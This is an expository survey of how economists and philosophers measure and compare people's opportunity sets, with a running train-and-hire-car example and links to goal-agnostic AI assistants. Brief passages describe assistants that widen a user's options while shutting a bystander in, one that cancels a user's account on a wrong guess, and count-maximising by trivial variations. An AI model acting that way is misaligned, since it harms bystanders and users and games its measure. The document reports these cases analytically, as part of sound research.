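# Measuring and aggregating people's opportunity sets in AI assistance

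## Opportunity sets and assistants that act among several people

A person's opportunity set is the set of options open to her, such as the jobs she could take or the ways she could travel to work. Economists and philosophers study opportunity sets because two people who do the same thing may have had very different freedom to do otherwise. The main difficulty is measuring that freedom. Most people would agree that someone who gains an option and loses none is at least as free as before, but it is much less clear who has more freedom when two people's options differ in kind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) met the same difficulty when they began building assistants that try to widen what a person can do without knowing what the person wants. Since 2025, some of them have also studied how such an assistant affects people other than the one it assists.

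### Options, menus and rankings

An option is something a person can choose or bring about, such as an action, a reachable state of the world or a way of life. Economists often call an opportunity set a menu. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), sets out the usual convention, in which the options on a menu are mutually exclusive and the person chooses the one that will come about.

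Both parts of that convention matter. If the option were picked at random, someone who prefers x to y would rather have a menu of only x than a menu of x and y, because they might get y. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a case in which a person's mortal enemy picks from the menu, so a longer menu can only hurt that person. So more options mean more freedom only for a person who controls the choice.

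Because options must exclude one another, deciding what counts as one option takes some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent who could hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. She can choose between two lives, each with something important missing, and a list of separate activities would make her look freer than she is.

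Suppose Ana and Ben each need to get to town. The possible options are a train, a red hire car and a blue hire car, and the cars differ only in colour. Ana lives near a station and near a hire firm that has only red cars, so her opportunity set is {train, red car}. Ben lives too far from the railway to use it, but his hire firm has red cars and a single blue one, so his set is {red car, blue car}. An opportunity profile is a list of each person's set, here Ana's and then Ben's.

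A freedom ranking compares opportunity sets by whether one offers at least as much freedom as another. Economists normally require it to be transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They do not always require it to be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of sets. Leaving two sets unranked is different from ranking them equal, because any real improvement to one of two equal sets breaks the tie, while two unranked sets may remain unranked after one of them improves.

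Nearly every freedom ranking in the literature satisfies monotonicity, the axiom that adding an option never lowers a set's rank. Strict monotonicity, which says that adding an option always raises the rank, is more contentious. It implies that Ana would gain freedom if her car hire firm offered her a second red car at a hundred times the price.

The most cautious ranking is set inclusion, which ranks one set above another only if it contains all of the other's options and at least one more. Foster describes it as the most incomplete ranking consistent with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires a ranking to place a set at least as high as any of its subsets, and set inclusion makes only those comparisons. It ranks {train, red car} above {train} but does not rank Ana's set against Ben's, because each has an option the other lacks.

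Set inclusion leaves many pairs of menus unranked. Three options make seven non-empty menus and 21 pairs of menus, of which set inclusion ranks 12. With ten options, it ranks only about 11% of pairs. The obvious remedy is to rank menus by the number of options they contain, and the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that this is the only ranking that satisfies three simple axioms. Foster objects to both methods, citing the "severe incompleteness" of set inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting.

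### Why unchosen options have value

The traditional method in economics values a menu by its best option alone. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one version of her life it is the only career open to her, and in another she chooses it from many plausible and desirable careers. The method treats the two as equivalent because Jill becomes an engineer in both. Many people feel that this omits something, but identifying what it omits requires an argument.

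One argument for preferring larger menus is that people often choose a menu before they know what they will want from it. Suppose Ana always rates a car at 6, but rates the train at 10 on ordinary days and at 2 on the three days in ten when she has heavy luggage. With the train alone, she averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. With both the train and the car, she averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Having the car available is worth an average of 1.2 a day to her, although she uses it only three days in ten. People's wants may also change permanently, and an option may disappear before they can use it; Barberà and colleagues give both as reasons to prefer the larger set.

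This argument is among the least controversial in the subject, but it depends entirely on uncertainty. If Jill's preferences were fixed and known, and engineering were certain to stay open to her, her other career options would add nothing. Anyone who still thinks those options are valuable needs a different kind of reason, and the survey by Barberà and colleagues collects several. John Stuart Mill argued that individual freedom to choose keeps a society diverse, and that the act of choosing develops a person's faculties. Robert Nozick argued that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to their own plan. Barberà and colleagues class only Nozick's argument as a claim about the intrinsic worth of freedom, since Mill's arguments concern what freedom produces.

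How much a blue car would add to Ana's menu depends on which of these reasons one accepts. If unchosen options matter as insurance, the blue car is worth having only in case the red one breaks down. If they matter because choosing exercises the mind, the blue car adds almost nothing, because either car will do and a choice that takes no thought doesn't develop the mind. The survey makes the same point about choosing between a good apple and a rotten one, where the answer is obvious. Only someone who values the number of options itself has a reason to credit Ana with a full extra unit of freedom.

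The best-known theory of this kind is the capability approach, pioneered by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. It assesses how people fare by what they are really able to do and be. A functioning is something a person has achieved doing or being, such as travelling or being well-nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person's capability set is an opportunity set whose options are ways of living. For an opportunity to be real, the person must be able to use it in practice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Resources are a poor guide to capabilities for the same reason. A bicycle gives much more mobility to someone who has learned to ride, lives near decent roads and faces no social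 ban on cycling than it gives to anyone else. Capability theorists call such circumstances conversion factors. Ben could hold the same rail pass as Ana and still be unable to take the train. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefer to assess capabilities rather than functionings chiefly because they do not want to privilege one account of the good life, and that motive reappears in the work on AI.

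### Why a designer might aim at options

A common way to build an assistant is to have it infer a person's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and then act to raise the score. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) notes that assistants often get the reward function wrong, and that maximising even a slightly wrong one can lead to unsafe behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds, drawing on earlier work, that human goals change, that observation may fail to identify them, and that any prediction of them is bound to be uncertain.

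Ana's travel shows how this could go wrong. She may have taken the train for a month because she likes trains, is short of money or dislikes traffic, and these explanations predict different choices if the fare doubles. An assistant that concluded she likes trains might close her account with the hire firm to save the fee, leaving her without a hire car the next time she has luggage. An assistant that kept both options open would not need to know why she takes the train.

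One existing answer is the assistance game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, in which the machine treats the person's utility function as unknown and learns about it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this still requires a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable. Sen's work on poverty suggests a further worry, since he documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. An assistant that learned such people's wants from their behaviour would learn the lowered ones, and could satisfy those wants while leaving the people with as few opportunities as before.

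Goal-agnostic assistance is meant to avoid these problems by widening what a person can do without inferring what the person wants. In some versions, the assistant increases the number of states the person can reach. Others use empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. A designer could instead try to give the machine a list of capabilities in Sen's sense, but as Heitzig and Potham remark, compiling such a list is hard, and the machine would need a deep understanding of what the entries mean.

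The approach has drawbacks of its own. The designer still has to model people, because Heitzig and Potham's system needs a model of how a person would behave under each of many possible goals, as well as a model of how the world responds. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic system can be useful as well as safe. They support it with proofs and stylised situations, and leave the empirical tests to a companion paper. In everyday use, someone who has just asked for a ticket on the nine o'clock train wants that ticket, and gains little from an assistant that gives her more ways to travel instead. Commercial products follow the user's goals; Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents its personal agent as one that "proactively helps people meet their goals". The case for aiming at options is stronger when the person has said nothing, or when doing an errand now would close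 off something she may want later.

### The people around the user

Early research on goal-agnostic assistance mostly paired one assistant with one simulated person, but real settings rarely involve only one person. Yang and colleagues distinguish the user, whom the assistant tries to help, from the bystander, who is also affected by its actions. A hospital robot might be helping a nurse, but it shares the corridors with patients and other staff. At home, the bystander may decide whether anyone uses the machine at all. Yang and colleagues cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who holds that patients will not regularly use a device, however much it helps them, unless it also makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

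Software agents also affect people other than their users. When an agent books the last table in a restaurant, another diner has one option fewer, and every negotiation involves another party. Meta's Muse books, buys and negotiates on its user's behalf (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. OpenAI opened a rival agent, Dots, to more users that December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

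Barberà and colleagues point out that when resources are scarce, a society that wants to give one person more freedom to choose may have to curtail someone else's. This trade-off does not always arise. In one of the small simulated worlds that Yang and colleagues built, the assistant opens a way through for both the user and the bystander. In others, assistants that worked to widen the user's options shut the bystander in, even though the two people were not competing and the design was not hostile to either.

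### Three questions about one blue car

Suppose Ana's assistant persuades Ben's car hire firm to send its only blue car to Ana's. Ana's opportunity set grows from {train, red car} to {train, red car, blue car}, and Ben's shrinks from {red car, blue car} to {red car}. Whether the assistant did well depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is how to measure a single person's opportunity set. Set inclusion shows that Ana has gained and Ben has lost, but not by how much. Counting options shows that Ana has gained one and Ben has lost one. Someone who thinks the colour of a car is irrelevant would say that neither has gained or lost anything of substance.

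Another question is how to compare sets between people. Ranking Ana's menus from worst to best for her is not enough to determine whether her gain is as large as Ben's loss. The two may differ in what they can do with the same car, as proponents of the capability approach stress. Ben also depends on the hire firm, while Ana can take the train, and a comparison might or might not account for that.

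The results for each person must then be combined into one judgement. Heitzig and Potham treat this as a separate step, computing each person's power before they aggregate over the population. In the example, Ana and Ben have two options each by counting before the car moves, and three and one afterwards. The total is four in both cases, so a rule that adds the counts ranks them equally, while a rule that favours equality ranks leaving the car where it was above moving it. Both rules require counts that are comparable between Ana and Ben. A designer who distrusts such comparisons could instead approve a change only when nobody's set loses an option, but that would always rule out moving the car, however much Ana needed it and however little Ben did.

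## Measuring freedom by counting options

Set inclusion can't rank Ana's {train, red car} against Ben's {red car, blue car}, but counting options ranks them equal and can compare any two finite menus. Few people find counting attractive at first. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, called it a "naive principle", yet they proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to use it. Most economists who responded tried to decide which axiom to reject. Some philosophers have defended counting, or at least some role for it.

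### Why leave preferences out

Pattanaik and Xu wanted to capture the value that freedom has in itself, apart from any use people make of it. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) reports in *Freedom of choice* that they thought this value should not depend on how much utility the options would bring. If it did, a person's freedom would change whenever her tastes changed. A prisoner could become freer by learning to want nothing outside his cell, and Ana would lose freedom if she stopped liking trains, even though they still ran.

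Political philosophers reach a similar position by asking who evaluates the options. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, considers a liberal state that needs to know whether a policy leaves its citizens less free. If its ranking of opportunity sets favours the options that officials admire, the state has taken sides in its citizens' disagreements about how to live. Garnett collects five reasons for neutrality. Officials may be wrong about what is valuable, and even correct views don't amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice. Everyone may benefit when a few people try unusual ways of living. Acting on one's own values is part of a good life, and it is illegitimate to coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject.

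Garnett builds on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ian Carter, whose book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) is about what it means to have more freedom than someone else. Freedom has specific value because of the particular things it lets people do, such as worship for a believer. It also has non-specific value, which is the value of having options regardless of what they are. Ranking menus by specific value requires someone to judge the options on them, but counting the options may be enough to rank menus by non-specific value.

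Comparing freedom between people gives another reason to count options. Carter warns in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* that treating a person's overall degree of freedom as a matter of values leads to grave problems of comparability. If we weight Ana's options by her values and Ben's by his, it is unclear what would make a unit of her freedom equal to a unit of his. If we weight both by the same values, we have to decide whose values to use. Counting avoids that decision, because two people who agree on what Ana's and Ben's options are will always agree on the count.

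### The theorem and its proof

Let X be a finite set of all the options under discussion, and let A and B be menus drawn from it, each with at least one option. Write A ≽ B when A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B when it offers more, and A ~ B when the two offer the same. The number of options in A is |A|. Pattanaik and Xu assume that every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself and that the ranking is transitive, but not that it is complete. Their axioms are these:

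- Indifference between single-option sets: {x} ~ {y} for all options x and y. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. A person with two options has more freedom than a person with just one of them.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both menus leaves their ranking as it was, and so does removing an option they share.

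The theorem is that only the cardinality ranking, on which A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, meets all three conditions. Counting meets them because all single-option menus have a count of one, two is more than one, and adding the same new option to two menus raises both counts by one. The proof that no other ranking meets them takes three steps.

The first step is to show that menus of equal size tie. For menus of one option, this is the axiom of indifference. Suppose it holds for all menus of n options, and let A and B have n + 1 options each. If they share an option c, removing it from both leaves two menus of n options, which tie by assumption. By independence, they still tie when c is added back, so A ~ B.

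If A and B share nothing, pick an option a from A and an option b from B, and call the remainders A′ and B′. These have n options each, so A′ ~ B′. Adding a to both gives A ~ B′ ∪ {a}. The menus B′ ∪ {a} and B have n + 1 options each and both contain B′, so they tie, as we have just seen. By transitivity, A ~ B.

Next, adding an option always raises a menu's rank. Let x be an option outside A, and pick any a in A. By strict monotonicity, {a, x} ≻ {a}. Now add the other members of A to both sides, one at a time, until the left side is A ∪ {x} and the right side is A. The left side ranks strictly higher at every step. If adding an option made the two sides equal in rank, then by independence they would have been equal before we added it.

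Finally, suppose A has more options than B. Let C be a subset of A with as many options as B. Then C ~ B because the sizes are equal, and A ≻ C because A is C with options added. So A ≻ B. Larger menus therefore rank above smaller ones and menus of equal size tie, which is the cardinality ranking.

Ana and Ben's menus are Pattanaik and Xu's own example, and the proof shows why they tie. The axiom of indifference stipulates that {train} ~ {blue car}, since each is a single option. Independence then extends the comparison to larger menus until every pair is ranked. For example, adding a red car to both menus gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}.

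Foster points out that the result resembles a familiar kind of theorem about sums. A row of ones and zeros can represent each menu, with one place for each option. If the order is train, red car, blue car, then Ana's menu is (1, 1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1, 1). Roughly, independence makes each place contribute separately to the total, strict monotonicity makes every contribution positive, and indifference between single options makes all the contributions equal.

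### Which axiom does the work

Strict monotonicity seems the easiest axiom to reject, since many people deny that every extra option adds freedom. Foster replaces it with the weak form, which allows {x, y} to tie with {x}. This admits only one more ranking, the trivial one in which all menus tie. The reason is that, for any two options x and y, either {x, y} ≻ {y} or {x, y} ~ {y}. In the first case, every menu of two options ranks above every menu of one, because menus of equal size tie, and the original theorem applies. In the second, applying independence repeatedly extends the tie to every menu.

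Monotonicity adds very little to the other axioms. Foster notes that if we knew only that one-option and two-option menus were comparable, the other axioms would leave three possible rankings: counting options, the trivial ranking, which treats all menus as equal, and counting backwards, so that more options mean less freedom. Monotonicity rules out counting backwards, and its strict form also rules out the trivial ranking.

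Foster next drops half of independence. He keeps the part about adding an option to both menus but gives up the part about removing one, which he thinks many reasonable views of freedom violate. Suppose Ana can get to work by bicycle or scooter, while a neighbour has only a bicycle. Someone then offers each of them a car with a driver, which both much prefer to a bicycle or scooter. One might well think that they are now equally free, although Ana was freer before. The removal half rules this out, because it implies that if they are equally free with the car, they were equally free without it.

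Without the removal half, and with weak monotonicity, the only possible rankings are counts capped at some number k. Each option up to the kth adds freedom, and later ones add nothing. Menus of equal size still tie, because the proof of that step only adds options to menus already known to tie. Let k be the size of the smallest menu that ties with X, the menu of everything. By monotonicity, all menus of k or more options tie with X. Each option up to the kth must add freedom. If one did not, some menu with fewer than k options would tie with a menu one option larger. Adding options to both would preserve the tie until they had k − 1 and k options, so a menu of k − 1 options would tie with X, contradicting the definition of k.

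Foster's results combine as follows, with indifference between single-option sets kept throughout.

| Monotonicity | Independence | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Adding and removing | Counting |
| Weak | Adding and removing | Counting, or all menus equal |
| Strict | Adding only | Counts capped at 2 or more |
| Weak | Adding only | Counts capped at 1 or more |

A cap of one makes all menus equal, and a cap as large as X gives the ordinary count. Caps in between can matter a good deal. With a cap of two, moving the blue car from Ben's hire firm to Ana's would not raise Ana's count, since she already had two options, but would lower Ben's from two to one.

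However, all of these rankings treat menus of the same size as equal. Foster concludes that indifference between single-option sets is the key axiom, and Klemisch-Ahlert's work supports this. She gives each option a positive weight and ranks menus by their total weight. Every such ranking satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, but only rankings with equal weights also satisfy indifference. If the train has a weight of 3 and each car a weight of 1, Ana's menu scores 4 and Ben's scores 2. If the blue car had a weight of 5 instead, Ben's menu would rank higher. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all possible weightings agree on how to rank two menus only when one menu contains every option in the other. Without the indifference axiom, the other two therefore don't determine how Ana's and Ben's menus compare until someone supplies the weights.

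Pattanaik and Xu blamed a different axiom, independence. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result and suggested dropping that axiom. Their car example counts against the half of independence that Foster keeps and calls unambiguous. Someone may accept that a person with only a train and a person with only a blue car are equally free, and still think that adding a red car would increase the first person's freedom more. Weighting the options does not solve this, because the red car has the same weight whichever menu it joins. Foster's diagnosis is right for anyone who objects that some options are better than others, but anyone who objects that some options are nearly the same has reason to reject independence too.

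### Where counting goes wrong

Counting options gives the most obviously absurd results when many of the options are nearly identical. Garnett compares choosing from a fridge of fifty identical cans of Coke with choosing from one of five hundred. The second fridge offers ten times as many options, but hardly anyone would care which they got. He also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose from many fonts and layouts for the licence. By a simple count, that state would offer twenty options if it had twenty designs, while a state that also allowed same-sex marriage but had only one design would offer two. An assistant that maximised the count could score very well by offering trivial variations.

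A count of options also doesn't reflect how good they are. Klemisch-Ahlert describes two options that are whole lives, one with adequate food and the basic liberties, and the other with starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. Adding either to a menu raises the count by one. She thinks they should not have the same weight, and that a menu with only the first should not tie with a menu with only the second.

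Sen makes the best-known objection to treating all single-option menus as equal. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one situation he may only walk normally, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Sen thinks it absurd to call his effective freedom the same in both, since he would choose to walk. He objects similarly to strict monotonicity, the rule that adding any option increases freedom, because someone who can already walk home gains no real freedom from permission to hop.

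The theorem also implies that the menu {walk} ties with {hop} and with {crawl} but ranks below {hop, crawl}, which has two options. This is even harder to accept, because someone who must choose between two miserable ways of getting home then counts as freer than someone who can simply walk. Foster traces this to the failure of what he calls composition, the principle that if a menu is at least as good as each of two others, it is also at least as good as the two combined. Counting violates this principle whenever the combined menu is larger than the menu it is compared with.

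One can correct for near-duplicates by counting only options that differ enough, and for bad options by considering preferences that the person has or might have. Both corrections use information that proponents of counting deliberately excluded.

### Quantity as one part of freedom

A defender of counting can accept all of these cases and still deny that they refute counting. Van Hees separates how much freedom a menu offers from how valuable that freedom is, and argues that preferences matter only to the second question. A person might therefore have a lot of freedom that has little value. On this view, Sen is worse off when he has to hop, but not necessarily less free.

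Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, makes another distinction, between freedom and freedom of choice. He argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. This weakens the usual defence of the axiom of indifference, which is that people with only one option have no choice. That is a good reason to say they all have equal freedom of choice, but a weaker reason to say they are equally free.

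Foster defends counting options in one situation, when nothing is known about them except that they are distinct. The objection that counting ignores quality then has little force, because there is no information about quality. He thinks this situation is rare, and that when a person's preferences are available, supporters of the axiom should explain why they set them aside. A goal-agnostic assistant falls somewhere between these cases, because it works without knowing the person's goal, but its designer knows that almost nobody wants to get home by hopping.

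Garnett gives the explanation that Foster asks for, though he gives counting a smaller role than Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. He thinks the value of a person's liberty depends on the specific value of the options, their variety and their number. He includes number because judgements of variety are not neutral. Most people would say that a choice between becoming a poet and becoming a baseball pitcher is more varied than a choice between pitcher and shortstop, another position on the same team. Someone who sorted professions by their first letter would say the opposite. We prefer the ordinary classification because of our practical interests, and other people may have different interests. Giving some weight to number makes the measure depend less on a single way of classifying options.

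Garnett leaves its weight to further philosophical argument. The weight would have to be small to fit the fridge example, where 450 extra cans make almost no difference to anyone.

Other philosophers want a number for a person's freedom as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* calls this overall freedom, and explains that people rely on it when they say that one society is freer than another, or that everyone should have equal freedom. But Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls held that freedom has no value as such, and that talk of equal or maximal freedom is shorthand for a good list of particular liberties, so on their view there is no overall amount of freedom to measure.

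Hillel Steiner takes the opposite view. He starts with a list of actions and divides the number a person is free to do by the number on the list. If the list is train, red car and blue car, Ana and Ben each score two thirds. He does not give valuable actions more weight. He also holds that a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it physically impossible, so a robber who says "your money or your life" has not yet made his victim unfree, because the victim can still refuse.

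Counting actions one at a time seems to imply that laws backed by punishment leave people as free as before. Carter answers this by counting combinations of actions instead. Suppose inspectors detain anyone who travels without a ticket. Ana can still board without one, and she can still attend a meeting in town, but she can no longer do both. Of the four combinations of boarding or not boarding without a ticket and attending or not attending the meeting, three remain. The same reasoning shows why people who must bow to a master to get what they want are less free than people who can get it unconditionally.

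Counting combinations still requires a decision about what counts as a single action. Carter measures actions by the physical changes a person can make to the world. The economist Robert Sugden objects, in Garnett's account, that this favours a physicist's view over a biologist's or an artist's, and that any other way of dividing up actions would favour some view too. Carter replies that one can have liberal reasons for choosing a measure that does not itself rank ways of life. Garnett agrees, because the reasons for valuing opportunity can also help decide how to measure it. Counting is then still possible, but it depends on an earlier judgement. If a designer lists each departure as a separate option, Ana counts as far freer than Ben because she has twenty trains a day, but if the designer lists only "train", they count as equally free.

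### An order without a scale

Even with the options settled, the theorem determines only which menus offer more freedom, not how much more. The axioms concern only whether one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, so any function that rises with the number of options, such as the count itself, its logarithm or its square, represents the same ranking.

| Options | Count | Logarithm (base 2) | Square |
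|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 64 |

If freedom is measured by the number of options, a second option and a third add the same amount. The second adds more if freedom is measured by the logarithm of that number, and the third adds more if it is measured by the square. Someone with eight options has four times as much freedom as someone with two by the count, three times as much by the logarithm and sixteen times as much by the square. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms are compatible with all of these figures.

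One attraction of the plain count is that the combined score of two menus with no options in common is the sum of their separate scores. Foster obtains this by scoring each option one if it is present and zero if it is absent. This is a convenient way to represent the ranking, but it is not evidence that a tenth option adds as much to a person's freedom as a second.

Checking whether two people are equally free, or whether everyone has at least the freedom of some minimum menu, requires only a common ranking of their menus. Maximising a society's total freedom also requires a numerical scale for how much freedom each menu gives. An assistant that sums gains and losses in freedom across people may choose differently depending on which scale its designer picked.

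## Counting only options that differ

Counting ranks Ana's {train, red car} equal to Ben's {blue car, red car}, but most people would say Ana has more freedom, because two cars that differ only in colour hardly differ. This intuition conflicts with independence, since {train} and {blue car} tie until the red car is added to both. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) borrows an older version of this idea from Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is worth more than a stone but denied that two angels must be worth more than an angel and a stone.

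Van Hees notes that Ian Carter argues against giving variety an independent role in measuring freedom. Giving it a role requires information about how alike the options are, and the proposals differ in how much they require.

### Grouping similar options

The rule in Pattanaik and Xu (2000), *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, requires the least information, only a judgment of whether each pair of options is similar. It divides a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other, and ranks menus by the number of groups. If the two cars are similar to each other and neither is similar to a train, Ana's menu has two groups and Ben's has one. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice: A Technical Comment*, showed that this is the only rule that satisfies indifference between single-option sets and two further axioms about the similarity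 relation.

Nehring and Puppe point out in *Diversity* that similarity does not always carry over from one pair to the next. A bicycle may be similar to an electric bicycle, and an electric bicycle to a moped, without a bicycle being similar to a moped. The electric bicycle can then be grouped with either of the others. The score is two either way, so the rule still works, but the score depends heavily on the threshold for similarity. Suppose Ana has twenty trains a day, an hour apart. If trains count as similar when they leave no more than an hour apart, a group can hold two of them and she has ten groups. If the limit is two hours, a group can hold three and she has seven.

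The rule ranks every pair of menus, but it ignores degrees of difference. Van Hees observes that if all options count as dissimilar, the rule only counts options. A choice between a blue train and a red bus would then offer as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

### Measuring the range of a menu

Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space whose dimensions are measurable features, such as cost and travelling time. The range of a menu is its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the menu's points. For two options, this is the line between them. One menu offers at least as much freedom as a second if the second's hull fits inside the first's, if necessary after shifting the second's hull or reflecting it along a dimension. Adding an option increases freedom only if the option lies outside the existing hull.

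Suppose the train takes 40 minutes and costs £10, while either car takes 30 minutes and costs £30. Ana's hull is a line. Ben's is a single point, because his cars take the same time and cost the same, so Ana has more freedom. If colour is added as a third dimension and the train is red, Ben's hull becomes a line along the colour dimension, while Ana's still runs across time and cost. Neither hull fits inside the other, so the two menus can no longer be ranked. Allowing rotations would make more menus comparable, but Klemisch-Ahlert doesn't allow them, since some dimensions may matter more than others. Rotating a line from cost to time would also treat a pound as equal to a minute, and the result would change if time were measured in hours.

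One of Klemisch-Ahlert's reasons for holding that an option inside the hull adds nothing is that people often choose repeatedly. If Ana alternates between the train and the car, she averages 35 minutes and £20 a trip, so a bus with those figures would not extend what she can achieve on average. This reason is much less convincing for choices that people can't average. Someone who may print only far-left and far-right pamphlets can't express a centrist view by alternating between them. Klemisch-Ahlert thinks that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions are allowed, and that also permitting moderate ones does not increase it. Van Hees finds this odd, and adds that many Western countries allow everything except extreme right-wing views. By this ranking, they would have less freedom of speech than a country that allowed only the two extremes.

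Klemisch-Ahlert also offers three ways to combine the range of options with their number. For example, three countries might permit different opinions on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

| Rule | Ranking of {0, 10}, {4, 5, 6} and {0, 5, 10} |
|---|---|
| Range alone | {0, 5, 10} and {0, 10} tie, above {4, 5, 6} |
| Number and range must agree | {0, 5, 10} is above both others, which it leaves unranked |
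| Number first, range to break ties | {0, 5, 10}, then {4, 5, 6}, then {0, 10} |
| Range first, number to break ties | {0, 5, 10}, then {0, 10}, then {4, 5, 6} |

All three combinations rank {0, 5, 10} above {0, 10}, which answers part of van Hees's objection. But if the number of options comes first, one extra centrist opinion can outweigh the whole width of the spectrum, and putting range first still ranks {0, 10} above {1, 2, ..., 9}. Klemisch-Ahlert thinks any more refined trade-off would need a justification based on the particular choice.

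### Comparing the most dissimilar pair

Bervoets and Gravel compare how much pairs of options differ, as in "walking and taking the train differ more than driving and taking the train". This allows for degrees of difference without assigning them numbers. They think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that the first pair differs exactly twice as much.

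They then propose three axioms. First, menus of two options rank by how much the two differ. Second, adding an option never lowers a menu's rank. Third, if a menu ranks at least as high as the union of every two of three separate collections of options, it ranks at least as high as the union of all three. The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three compares menus only by how much their two most dissimilar options differ.

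In their own example, the possible ways to travel are by foot, bike, car and train, and the pairs, from most to least dissimilar, are:

1. foot and train
2. car and foot
3. bike and train
4. bike and car
5. car and train
6. bike and foot

The menu {foot, train} ranks above {bike, car, train}, which is plausible, but it also ties with the menu of all four options. Since {foot, train} ranks at least as high as every other pair, the third axiom implies that it ranks at least as high as any three options, and then at least as high as all four. Bervoets and Gravel find this counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair, and so on, which would rank the full menu first. But a large menu of moderately different options would still rank below a single pair that differed slightly more.

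These rules disagree about the effect of moving Ben's blue car to Ana's hire firm. Under Bervoets and Gravel's ranking, Ana gains nothing if a train differs equally from a car of either colour, but Ben falls to the bottom, tied with everyone else who has only one option. Under Pattanaik and Xu's grouping, or a measure of range in time and cost, the move makes no difference to either of them.

### Distances and attributes

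Several moderate differences can outweigh one large difference only if we measure differences numerically. Suppose we know the distance between any two options. A natural replacement for independence then has two parts. If two menus tie, adding the same option to both favours the menu from which that option is more distant. If one menu is already ahead, it stays ahead when the new option is at least as distant from it as from the other menu. Van Hees shows that this replacement can lead to contradictions.

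Suppose holidays differ only in length, from one week to four, and an option's distance from a menu is its distance from the nearest option on that menu. The menus {1} and {4} tie, since each has a single option. A three-week holiday is further from {1} than from {4}, so adding it to both gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on either of these menus, so adding it next gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first, the same reasoning gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2} and then {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. The ranking of the same two final menus therefore depends on the order in which we add the options.

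Van Hees derives a similar contradiction if distance means distance from the furthest option. Adding up the distances to every option on the menu avoids this, but then a near-copy of an existing option can add more than an option unlike any already there, because the near-copy may be far from all the others. Some authors avoid the contradictions with a weaker independence axiom, so Van Hees's results don't rule out every measure based on distance.

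Nehring and Puppe instead give each attribute a weight and score a menu by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has, counting each attribute once. If "train" and "car" each have a weight of 4, and "red" and "blue" as car colours each have a weight of 1, Ana scores 9 and Ben scores 6. A second car adds only the weight of its colour. However, someone has to choose the attributes and weights, and ten options can have up to 1,023 attributes, one for each non-empty set of options.

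### What counts as one option

All of these methods take judgements of similarity as given. Bervoets and Gravel call the relation they rely on a "black box". They suggest that a car and a bicycle may seem more different than two cars because switching between a car and a bicycle would affect most travellers' satisfaction more than switching between two cars. Explaining similarity this way would bring back the preferences that this approach was meant to avoid.

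Asking people to group the options themselves may not settle which options count as different. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that subtle changes in how they presented options influenced how people grouped them, and that people's choices varied with the grouping. They observed this when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and chose from a menu.

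As with Ana's twenty trains, any count also changes when a designer splits one option into several or merges several into one. Here are four ways to list the same opportunities for Ana and Ben.

| What the designer lists | Ana's count | Ben's count |
|---|---|---|
| Train; car | 2 | 1 |
| Train; red car; blue car | 2 | 2 |
| Each of 20 train departures; car | 21 | 1 |
| Train; each colour of car, by the half day or full day | 3 | 4 |

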